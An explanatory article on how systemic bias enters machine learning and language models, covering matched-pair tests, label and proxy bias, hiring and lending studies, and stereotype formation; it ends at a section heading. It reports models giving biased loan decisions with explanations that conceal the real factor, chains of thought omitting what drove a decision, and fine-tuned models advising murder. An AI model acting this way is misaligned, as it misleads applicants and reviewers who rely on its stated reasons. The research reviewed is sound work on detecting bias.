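# Systemic bias embedded in machine learning models, and why it can stay hidden in their decisions

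## What embedded systemic bias means and how it is measured

Systemic bias is an advantage or disadvantage to a social group that results from how institutions work, whether or not anyone intends it. Machine learning models, which learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, can absorb this bias from the records and text that institutions produce. Embedded bias is systemic bias that a model has learned this way and carries in its parameters, the numbers set during training. It can influence who gets a loan, an interview or a university place even though no rule in the system mentions any group.

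A single loan application shows why this can be hard to notice. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model (a program that reads and writes text) from the company Anthropic, two versions of the same application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. Both explanations cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable problem in the rejection but as outweighed by good creditworthiness in the approval. Neither explanation mentioned religion, so a bank employee who saw only one of them would have had no reason to question it. Across 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

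### Systemic, statistical and human bias

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines systemic bias as bias that results from procedures and practices that favour some social groups and devalue others. It can occur without conscious prejudice, as long as most people follow the existing rules. The paper's main examples are institutional racism and sexism, but it also includes everyday infrastructure that shuts out people with disabilities.

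They distinguish this from statistical bias and human bias. Statistical bias is a consistent error that arises when the data do not represent the population, or when a model fits its examples too loosely or too closely. Human bias covers the mental shortcuts of the people who build a system, interpret its output or fill in missing information. These shortcuts are mostly unconscious, so knowing about them is not enough to control them.

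These biases can occur together at one lender. Suppose a bank spent decades refusing most applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Its loan book reflects that systemic bias. The book holds few repayment histories from those neighbourhoods, so a model trained on it will estimate their risk badly, which is statistical bias. A loan officer who half expects applicants from there to default will accept a low score without checking it.

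More data can fix a sampling error, but it can't fix bias that comes from real inequality in the past, because even a complete and accurate record of biased lending contains that bias. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, define statistical bias as a difference between a model and real-world data. A model could match the bank's records perfectly and still pass on the old policy, so their claim that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias seems too strong. Their point that reducing statistical error does not automatically remove discrimination holds up better.

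NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks, adds that each of these biases can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. It also cautions that reducing a system's harmful biases does not necessarily make it fair, since people with disabilities may still be unable to use it. NIST is now revising the framework, and in a July 2025 plan the White House told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

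### A shift in decisions and a judgement of unfairness

In its descriptive sense, a bias is a systematic shift: some attribute of the input moves decisions in a consistent direction. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word this way and leave open whether a given shift is improper. A model that approves more applicants with low debts is biased in this sense, and nobody minds. Emory and Grossman make the point with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who sneaks it into a game cheats the other players. Students who build the same die, because their teacher has openly promised the class better grades for more sixes, cheat no one. (Engineers also use "bias" for a type of parameter in a neural network, which has nothing to do with any of this.)

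Calling a system biased, in the normative sense, means claiming that it causes harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained which behaviours were harmful, to whom, or why. It distinguished allocational harms, where a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities such as credit and jobs, from representational harms, where a system demeans, stereotypes or fails to recognise a group. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it, while 58 proposed techniques that addressed stereotyping. Research up to 2020 therefore dealt much more with what language systems associate with groups than with what they decide about people.

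An experiment can show that a sentence about an applicant's religion changes loan approvals, but judging that effect wrong requires a further premise. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, provides one by forbidding creditors to consider an applicant's religion. It is harder to judge a model that favours applicants who write formal English, because it might be rewarding care or penalising immigrants, and counting its decisions can't show which description is right.

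### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US law classifies discrimination differently, as disparate treatment or disparate impact. Schwartz and colleagues define disparate treatment broadly, as a decision that treats a person less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral. Emory and Grossman describe disparate treatment as intentional, which fits awkwardly with models because a bank's model can change its decisions in response to a sentence about religion even if nobody at the bank intended that.

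A model can treat groups equally and still have an unequal impact on them. A lender that rejects everyone from one postcode treats all religions there alike, so changing the religion on a file would not change the decision. But if a religious minority mostly lives in that postcode, its approval rate still falls. The postcode is then a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership even when no feature names the group. Conversely, a model can mark down every application from one group and still approve both groups at the same rate, if that group has stronger finances.

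Measures of group results can also conflict. *AI Insights*, guidance on language models that the UK government updated in March 2026, lists demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a given outcome, and equal opportunity, which compares error rates. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 600 in one group and 400 in the other would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, making no errors but approving 60% of one group and 40% of the other. To bring both rates to 50%, the bank would have to refuse 100 people who would repay in the first group and lend to 100 people who would default in the second. Which result is fairer depends partly on why the repayment rates differ, and past discrimination in jobs or wages may be the reason.

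The legal status of unequal results is unsettled. In 2022 Schwartz and colleagues cited the federal guideline on hiring, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They also reported that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a gap must be large enough to matter in practice, as well as statistically significant. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, but it is unclear whether courts will agree with it, according to a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). For the bureau, a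 complaint about lending decisions must now be based on unequal treatment, which an outsider cannot determine from approval rates.

### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build language models in stages. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the parameters that set how strongly its small processing units affect one another. Over weeks or months, the model comes to represent abstract patterns in the data that no programmer selected. If the text mostly mentions some group in connection with crime, the model can learn that association in the same way.

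Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards can be based on human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and coding, on whether the answer is correct. Because post-training is meant to make a model helpful and acceptable, it can suppress a bias, but it can also add one if the people giving feedback hold that bias.

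Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or alongside an answer. This helps with complex problems and gives readers something to check. But the model generates the chain of thought just as it generates the answer, and it may omit factors that influenced the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat it as an output to monitor, without assuming that it accurately describes the model's internal computation.

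### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

A matched-pair test gives a model two inputs that differ only in a group signal and compares the decisions. Imagine 1,000 loan files, each in a version that mentions religion A and a version that mentions religion B, with these results:

| | Version B approved | Version B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Version A approved | 480 | 60 |
| Version A rejected | 30 | 430 |

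The model approves 540 files in version A and 510 in version B, a gap of 3 percentage points. The decisions agree in 910 pairs, which contribute nothing to the gap, so the evidence comes from the 90 discordant pairs, where the decision changed between versions.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, starts by supposing that religion makes no difference. Each flip is then as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. Ninety tosses give 45 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √90/2, or about 4.7. Sixty is 15 above that average, some 3.2 standard deviations. The test statistic is the square of this distance, and it simplifies to:

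(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

If religion made no difference, a value of 10 or more would turn up about twice in a thousand such experiments (p ≈ 0.002).

Pairing makes such a small gap detectable. If the 540 and 510 approvals had come from two separate sets of 1,000 applicants, an ordinary comparison of the rates would give p ≈ 0.18, because variation among applicants could easily produce the gap. The number of pairs also matters. With 100 pairs, six flips one way and three the other would produce the same 3-point gap, but the statistic would be only 1 and p about 0.3. A researcher who tests many traits also needs a stricter threshold, since at the usual 0.05, two or three traits in fifty will look significant by chance. The usual remedy, which Arcuschin and colleagues apply, is to divide the threshold by the number of traits. For fifty traits that gives 0.001, and the invented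 example would no longer be significant.

A single file can't show this kind of bias, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The same application can get different answers on different runs, so some decisions would flip without any edit. In the example, 30 decisions flipped towards B and 60 towards A. About 30 of those 60 may also be random, but there is no way to tell which from the files. The real loan application illustrates the bias, but the evidence for it is the gap over 2,500 inputs. An applicant gets one decision and one reason, and never sees the other version of the file.

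The method depends on changing only the attribute being tested, which is hard to guarantee. In the loan case, the applicant had the name Miguel Garcia and a Hindu affiliation, and the model may have responded to this unlikely combination as much as to the religion. A matched-pair test also doesn't show where a tendency came from. The advantage for minority religions might come from pre-training text, from post-training meant to counter prejudice, or from some quirk of the test files.

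### Where a bias can go unseen

A decision process starts with the input file and goes through the model's internal computation, its stated reasons, its output and any human review before reaching the final outcome. Bias can go unnoticed at several of these stages.

Some embedded bias consists of associations, such as a link between one group and crime or between another and science. A direct test uses explicit questions about groups, so it may miss these associations in a model that has learned in post-training to answer such questions fairly. Detecting them requires an indirect test, in which researchers infer bias from associations or choices where the group is not the apparent subject.

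A model's stated reasons can also hide a bias, as the debt-to-income ratio did. An unverbalized bias is a factor that measurably shifts a model's decisions but rarely appears in its chain of thought as a justification. A model can also have a latent bias, which means it holds group information internally that causes no gap in its ordinary outputs but changes its decisions when something strengthens it. Tests that compare only outputs will miss this kind of bias.

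Averages can hide bias. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It approves 80% of group A's 500 small-loan applications and 40% of that group's 500 mortgage applications. For group B, it approves 70% of 750 small-loan applications and 30% of 250 mortgage applications. Both groups end with 600 approvals, even though group B's approval rate is 10 percentage points lower for each product. The totals match because group B applies for more small loans, which the lender approves more often. Group figures can also miss harm to an individual. Schwartz and colleagues point to US disability law, under which an assessment may unlawfully screen out one person because of a disability even when disabled people as a group score as well as everyone else.

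Schwartz and colleagues doubt that human review is a dependable safeguard, because people easily come to rely too much on systems that are only supposed to advise them. A reviewer who reads one file at a time, with a sensible financial reason attached, also has no other files to compare it with.

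## How historical data puts bias into a model

A model learns to make decisions from past cases with recorded answers. Engineers call each answer a label, such as "hired" or "not hired" for a job applicant, or "repaid" or "defaulted" for a borrower. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and it uses no other definition of a good applicant. If the labels come from managers who preferred men, the model can match them more closely by preferring men too.

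### Past decisions as labels

The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on interviews with five people who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

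Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the models could still sort candidates in other ways. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". These verbs are proxies for gender, but a reader checking the model for bias could easily take them for signs of drive.

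The case illustrates the mechanism well, but the evidence is thin. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources and doesn't specify whether the models learned from who got hired or only from who applied. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random, so gender bias was not the only reason to abandon it. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

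Researchers can also get labels by asking people to judge examples. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) tested programs trained on such judgements to detect abusive tweets. One program marked about 11% of tweets in a collection associated with Black users as hate speech, compared with 6% in a collection associated with white users. For abusive language, the figures were almost 18% and 8%. Some of that difference could reflect what people wrote, but *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) cites other work in which features of African American English themselves made an "offensive" label more likely.

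### How a proxy can widen a gap

Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 qualified job applicants. Past employers hired 80% of those in A and 40% of those in B. Some feature, perhaps a hobby or a turn of phrase, appears in 80% of A's applications and 20% of B's. It has nothing to do with ability, and past employers ignored it, so within each group they hired people with and without it at the same rate.

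| | Group A | Group B | Both groups | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the feature | 400 | 100 | 500 | |
| Hired, of these | 320 | 40 | 360 | 0.72 |
| Lack the feature | 100 | 400 | 500 | |
| Hired, of these | 80 | 160 | 240 | 0.48 |

A model without access to group membership can only compare people who have the feature with people who lack it. It predicts a hiring probability of 0.72 for people with the feature and 0.48 for people without it, and both match past hiring rates. If a new employer selects everyone who scores above 0.5, it takes everyone with the feature and nobody else, which is 80% of qualified people in group A and 20% in group B. The gap in selection rates grows from 40 percentage points to 60, and the impact ratio, which is B's selection rate divided by A's, falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

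Most of this widening comes from the cutoff. The average score is 0.67 in A and 0.53 in B, a gap of only 14 points, because the feature is an imperfect guide to the group. A lottery in which each person's chance equaled their score would have narrowed the old gap. The cutoff instead turns a moderate difference in scores into a yes for everyone above it and a no for everyone below it. A cutoff of 0.45 would let everybody through, and the gap would disappear.

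The new employer also hires fewer people than past employers did, 500 instead of 600, but that explains only part of the change. If it hired 600 by taking everyone with the feature and choosing the last 100 by lot, it would hire 84% of A and 36% of B, a gap of 48 points, which is still wider than before.

Removing the group from the file helps here, because a model given the group would predict 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and the same cutoff would select all of A and none of B. But real files contain far more than one proxy. Amazon's models could use 50,000 terms, and enough weak clues combined can identify a group almost as well as an explicit entry. As a model combines more clues, its decisions get closer to those of a model given the group.

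Ordinary checks would not catch the problem. A matched-pair test on the stated group would find no effect, just as it would for the lender that rejects a whole postcode. The model would agree with the old records in 620 of 1,000 cases, slightly better than the 600 from predicting that everyone was hired. The records don't show that the people past employers rejected were just as qualified.

Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 commentary that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, call the practice of deleting sensitive data "fairness through unawareness". Their example is a parole algorithm that ignores ethnicity but uses the number of previous offences, which can itself reflect racial bias in policing. Almost every useful feature may carry some trace of such bias, so a developer who deletes them all may have nothing left to train on. Stanford University's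 *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes an analysis of 4 million real job applications that found bias against Black and Asian candidates.

### A convenient measure in place of the real target

The employer in the example wanted qualified people, but its labels recorded whom earlier employers had chosen. This is label bias, in which the labels misrepresent the real target more for one group than for another. Developers can also cause it by choosing a label because it is easy to obtain.

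Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, found racial bias in a risk-scoring tool widely used in American healthcare. Health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Places are limited, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out, so the score should pick out the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, US organisations apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. The tool that Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool underestimated Black patients' needs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity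 would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Two people may have equally severe diabetes, but one sees specialists regularly and has medical costs of $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and has costs of $7,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly will still rank the second person as less in need of help. More accurate predictions can't fix this, because cost is the wrong thing to predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the real tool predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. An audit that only compared its accuracy across races would therefore have missed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the tool's scores with signs of illness, which the model had not been trained to predict.

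The remedy is a label closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Features can cause a similar problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury predicted strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they are signs that a person sees doctors often. Such a model may work differently for people who rarely get care.

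This evidence is much stronger than the Amazon story because Obermeyer and colleagues could compare a live system's scores with patients' health. Outsiders usually have to guess at causes, since companies tend to keep their commercial algorithms private. But the team studied only one algorithm at one academic medical centre and cautioned that other installations might differ, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes. The 17.7% and 46.5% are therefore not national figures.

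### Uneven coverage

Even with a good label, the data may include too few records of a group for a model to estimate its risk precisely. Suppose two groups both default on 10% of loans, but a bank has 10,000 records for the first and 100 for the second. The standard error of the estimated default rate is 0.3 percentage points for the first group and 3 points for the second. A bank that adds two standard errors as a safety margin would put their risks at 10.6% and 16%. If it refuses anyone above 12%, it rejects everyone in the second group, although both groups repay equally well.

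Kusner and Loftus observe that when face-detection software struggles to find Black faces, its makers probably trained it mostly on white ones. News pictures would not correct this imbalance. Ibrahim (2024), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias*, examined 123,337 images from the *New York Times* and Fox News and found that racial and gender minorities were underrepresented and, when they did appear, less prominent. Sparse data can also hide the bias it causes. The 2021 survey of race in language technology cites a suggestion that gender bias is easier to find than racial bias in some datasets because they contain too few examples about race.

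Training data can also cover time unevenly. *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* (Savage, 2025) describes a program that assigns topic tags to news stories. The program was trained on *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007, and one of its tags was "blacks". Researchers at Northeastern University, the University of Copenhagen and the news-research project Media Cloud gave it later stories. It recognised coverage of the Black Lives Matter movement when a story spelled out the name, but missed stories that used only "BLM", an abbreviation that emerged after 2007. It also attached the tag "blacks" to a Fox News story about hatred of Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the story contained the word "racism".

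The program failed on "BLM" because of missing data, and newer articles would probably fix that. It got the story about Asians wrong for a different reason. In the old articles, words about racism appeared so regularly in stories about Black Americans that the program treated the two as the same subject. A newsroom that used the tags to count its coverage of each group would get both totals wrong.

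### From word frequencies to expectations

Language models learn such links on a much larger scale. In pre-training, the label is the next word of the text (strictly, the next fragment of a word) instead of an entry in a "hired" or "not hired" column. At each position, the model gives every possible next word a probability. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so a confident wrong guess receives a large penalty.

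Suppose the training text follows "the nurse said that" with "she" 90 times and "he" 10 times. A model that gives each word a 50% probability gets an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives "she" 90% gets 0.33, and one that gives it 99% gets 0.47. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so training pushes the model to reproduce the imbalance without exaggerating it. A program that uses the model can still exaggerate the imbalance. If it always picks the most likely word, it will write "she" every time, just as the hiring cutoff turned 0.72 and 0.48 into yes and no.

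A model learns from how often things appear in its training text, which may not match how often they occur in the world. It can also connect words that rarely appear together. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives the example of *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, the site of a battle in ancient Greece. Writers seldom mention the two together, but they use "outnumbered" about both, and a model can connect them through that word. In the same way, a model could link a group to a trait even if no sentence in its training data attributed that trait to the group.

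Researchers can fine-tune an existing model, training it further on selected text, to see how its predictions change. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on tweets by American partisans took on the biases in those tweets. A larger experiment used novels.

### The "time capsules" experiment

For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 popular novels, mostly from bestseller lists, and sorted them by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They fine-tuned three language models separately on each decade. Then they asked each resulting model to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each, and used GPT-4 to classify the answers. In a check on 50 cases, GPT-4 classified 92% correctly.

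These are some of the results for Meta's Llama 3 70B model. Many answers mentioned no group, so the shares for a prompt do not add up to 100%.

| Answer | 1950s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO is a woman | 8% | 8% | 4% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| CEO is a man | 60% | 62% | 62% | 36% | 36% | 42% |
| Mathematician is Black | 28% | 28% | 22% | 28% | 14% | 6% |
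| Person defacing a monument is Muslim | 22% | 18% | 36% | 26% | 38% | 48% |

All seven versions start from the same model and differ only in the novels used to train them, so differences too large for chance must come from the books. More recent books reduced some biases and worsened others. The model portrayed women as CEOs more often, but it almost stopped portraying mathematicians as Black, and it linked Muslims to vandalism more strongly.

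The historical explanations are weaker. Madhusudan and colleagues link the rise in female CEOs in the 1990s to third-wave feminism, but from 4% to 12% is a change from two answers to six. They link the rise in answers about Muslims in the 2000s, from 26% to 38%, to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the rise between the 1970s and the 1980s was larger. With 50 answers per version, only the larger changes over the whole period are clearly more than noise.

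The paper's conclusion that the answers come mainly from the books is also doubtful. The term "CEO" does not occur in the 1950s novels, so the 1950s version must have drawn its answer from other material, including what it learned in pre-training. It also seems unlikely that bestsellers of the 1950s had more Black mathematicians than white ones, yet that version named white mathematicians in only 20% of its answers. Madhusudan and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that the three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning, with each making the nurse a woman about 70% of the time. But models from different companies learn from much the same internet text, so they could have given similar answers without the books. The experiment shows that a fairly small set of books can shift a model's answers, but it is harder to say how much of the final bias came from them.

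### Whether harmful bias is inevitable

Resnik argues that no amount of care will solve this problem while language models keep their present design. He compares three facts about nurses in America today. Nurses work in healthcare, which is part of what the word means. They often wear blue at work, which merely happens to be true, and nobody minds if a system relies on it. They are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which also happens to be true because most nurses are women, but a party guest who assumed that a woman in a dress was a nurse would cause offence even if the odds favoured the guess. The model receives all three facts in the same form, as words that tend to occur near each other. Its training rewards only accurate prediction, so Resnik concludes that it has no basis for distinguishing acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones.

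He expects little from post-training. He argues that human feedback replaces the biases of countless writers with those of far fewer raters and the developers who instruct them. Norms also change, sometimes within weeks, while companies release models months apart. And developers stop the model from moving too far from its pre-trained state, because otherwise it would lose the abilities that make it useful.

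Standard feedback training penalises departures from the original model, which makes the model's existing associations harder to remove. Developers maximise the reward minus this penalty, which has a weight β. In the ideal solution, the odds between two words equal the original odds multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. If "she" starts nine times as likely as "he", then "he" needs a reward advantage of β × ln 9, about 2.2β, to make the odds even. Feedback can therefore cancel an association in the sentences that raters judge if the reward difference is large enough, but this doesn't guarantee that the association will disappear from sentences that no rater sees.

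Resnik is right that training on prediction alone won't filter out stereotypes, but he goes too far in claiming that the model has *no* basis for telling them apart from other patterns. The training text also contains people complaining that strangers assumed they were nurses, along with style guides and court rulings on discrimination, and a model can learn the norm against stereotyping from these. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the norm when asked, but thinks its answers are poor evidence about its internal representations, since a model can describe a group favorably and still treat its members worse. That is a good reason to distrust direct tests. It doesn't show that the distinction is missing inside the model, and Resnik acknowledges that he has no proof.

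Resnik's definition of harmful bias also distinguishes between representing an association and acting on it. He compares a model's output when it uses everything it represents about an input with its output when unacceptable information, such as gender, is removed. (His formula uses the inverse of the divergence between the two, which would make bias greatest when removing gender changes nothing, so he must mean the divergence itself.) By this definition, a model could represent the fact that most nurses are women and still show no harmful bias when it ranks candidates for a nursing job. Resnik's argument implies that biased associations are close to inevitable, but whether they lead to biased decisions depends on the later steps. Experiments are needed to determine how well attempts to remove learned associations work.

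Resnik also cites work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write malicious computer code and found that the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including a suggestion to have a husband killed. Resnik takes this as evidence that developers can foresee little of what will happen when they adjust a model. The result may also count against his pessimism, because narrow training might spread good behaviour widely too. He limits his conclusion to general-purpose models trained only on a huge, largely unselected body of human text. He also reports finding almost no systematic studies of harm from language models outside the laboratory, so the size of the practical problem remains unclear.

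### Stereotypes about invented groups

The biases described so far came from the data. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could form a stereotype that no data contained. The team, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, used a game from psychology in which the player advises the mayor of a fictional city on filling jobs. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one each from groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one applicant, learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and tries to get as many successes as possible. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

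The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how confined each group became to certain classes. Their index is 2 minus the average entropy, in bits, of the groups' job distributions. It is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if every group is split evenly between two of them, and 2 if every group is confined to one.

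| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with chain of thought | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models segregated the groups more than people did. Newer and larger models did so more than their predecessors, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku. Yet the newer and larger models do better on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias that uses single questions. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, and the trend gives no reason to assume that they would play more fairly.

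The likely cause is too little exploration. If a Tufa doctor succeeds, the model hires another, who also succeeds nine times out of ten. It never learns that a Weki doctor would have done equally well, and switching would not improve its results because any other choice would also succeed 90% of the time.

Two checks suggest that any meaning the invented names carried from the training data was not the main cause. The group that ended up with a given class of job varied from run to run, about as much as it did among human players. When the researchers gave models one vacancy at a time with no feedback, and pooled 400 such choices, the index stayed between 0.03 and 0.23. Wu and colleagues note that this is below the 0.25 expected from random choice, but that comparison is too generous because 0.25 is the chance level for only 40 choices, and smaller samples look more uneven by chance. For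 400 evenly spread choices, the chance level would be around 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.23 when it answered directly, probably did start with some preference among the names, and its assignments also varied least between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.04, so the names are unlikely to have been the main cause for that model.

In another version, the groups did differ. Each was best at one class of job, with a 90% success rate, and had rates of 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the rounds did not help. No player could have done much better with 40 hires, which leave only two or three for each of the 16 combinations of group and job class. The models were wrong to sort the groups so firmly without evidence that could support it.

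Asking for a chain of thought reduced the segregation only slightly, and making the models' outputs more random did little. When applicants for refugee resettlement also had an age and an education level, most models relied less on ethnicity. The most effective change was a variety bonus, which gave a player an extra point for the first hire from a group in a class of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. With it, almost every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random choice would. But if groups differ in what they are good at, perhaps because of unequal schooling, the bonus reduces the number of successful hires.

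The game shows that models do not only inherit their biases, since nobody has written anything prejudiced about the Weki. Inheritance may still play a part, because the habit of generalising from a few early successes may come from training. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) also casts doubt on the view that bias is only inherited. It found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen leaned towards options that other people had reportedly chosen, even when the report made clear that the choices did not reflect anyone's preferences, so a model can pick up a bias from a description of such behaviour.

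Better historical data would remove much of the bias that the Amazon and health-cost models learned, but it would not have prevented the segregation in the game. That bias formed in the record of the conversation, not in the model's parameters, so a new game starts without it. If an employer let a model learn from its own hires over months, the record would not reset. And if the employer later used those hires as labels to train another model, the historical data would contain a stereotype that began with a few lucky appointments.

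## Experiments that change only the applicant's name or gender

Researchers have sent matched applications to employers since at least 1970, long before they tested models this way. In the best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, giving each one a name common among white or Black Americans. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls for an interview. Because the economists assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

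This experiment is easier to run on a language model than on employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would get suspicious, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to vary the résumés and compare averages. A model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last one, so researchers can change only the name on a résumé and compare the model's answers.

### Claude 2.0 and 70 kinds of decision

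*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies to run such experiments on a large scale. The Anthropic team used a model to draft 70 yes-or-no questions about topics such as job offers, mortgages, organ transplants and dates. "Yes" was always the better answer for the person. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial categories, which made 9,450 prompts for Claude 2.0. A second set of prompts replaced the stated race and gender with a name, such as Jalen Washington.

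The researchers recorded the probability p that the model gave to "yes", rather than its answer, and converted it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is its log odds minus those of a white man aged 60. If he had a 50% chance of a "yes", a group with a score of 1 would have a 73% chance. Log odds change more per percentage point near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.75. A score can therefore reflect a difference that changes no decision, since a system that always chooses the more likely answer would approve an applicant at 90% as well as one at 95%.

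Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The pattern held across most of the questions and several rewordings, although it was stronger with emotional wording and weaker with a formal list of facts. When the questions used names instead of stating race and gender, the racial advantages became much smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

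Tamkin and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. In two of the most effective versions, they told the model either that the law forbids considering protected characteristics, or that these characteristics appeared in the profile only because of a technical quirk and it should decide as if they had been removed. With these instructions, the average score was about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. Because a model can remove all discrimination by giving everyone the same answer, they also compared the new decisions with the original ones and found a correlation of about 0.92.

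### Rankings that favour white names

In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington found a bias in the opposite direction in a different kind of model. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers rather than answering questions, and texts with similar content get similar lists. A recruiter's search tool can use such a model to rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. The applicant's name is part of the text, so changing it alters the numbers a little and can move the résumé up or down the ranking.

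The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes how Wilson and Caliskan put different names on more than 550 real résumés and had three models rank them. The models favored white-associated names 85% of the time. They favored names common among Black people less than 10% of the time and never favored Black men's names, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*. These percentages measure how often the models favored a group, not how strongly, so they can't be compared directly with a gap in ratings.

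The models generally favored men and white people. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also reports that Black men fared worst, whereas Black women would have come last if the two biases simply added up. An audit that tested race and gender separately would have missed this. Wilson and Caliskan also found that rankings depended on a document's length and on how common a name is in written text. Some of the racial gap may therefore arise because certain names appeared less often in the models' training data.

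### Ratings and choices that favour women

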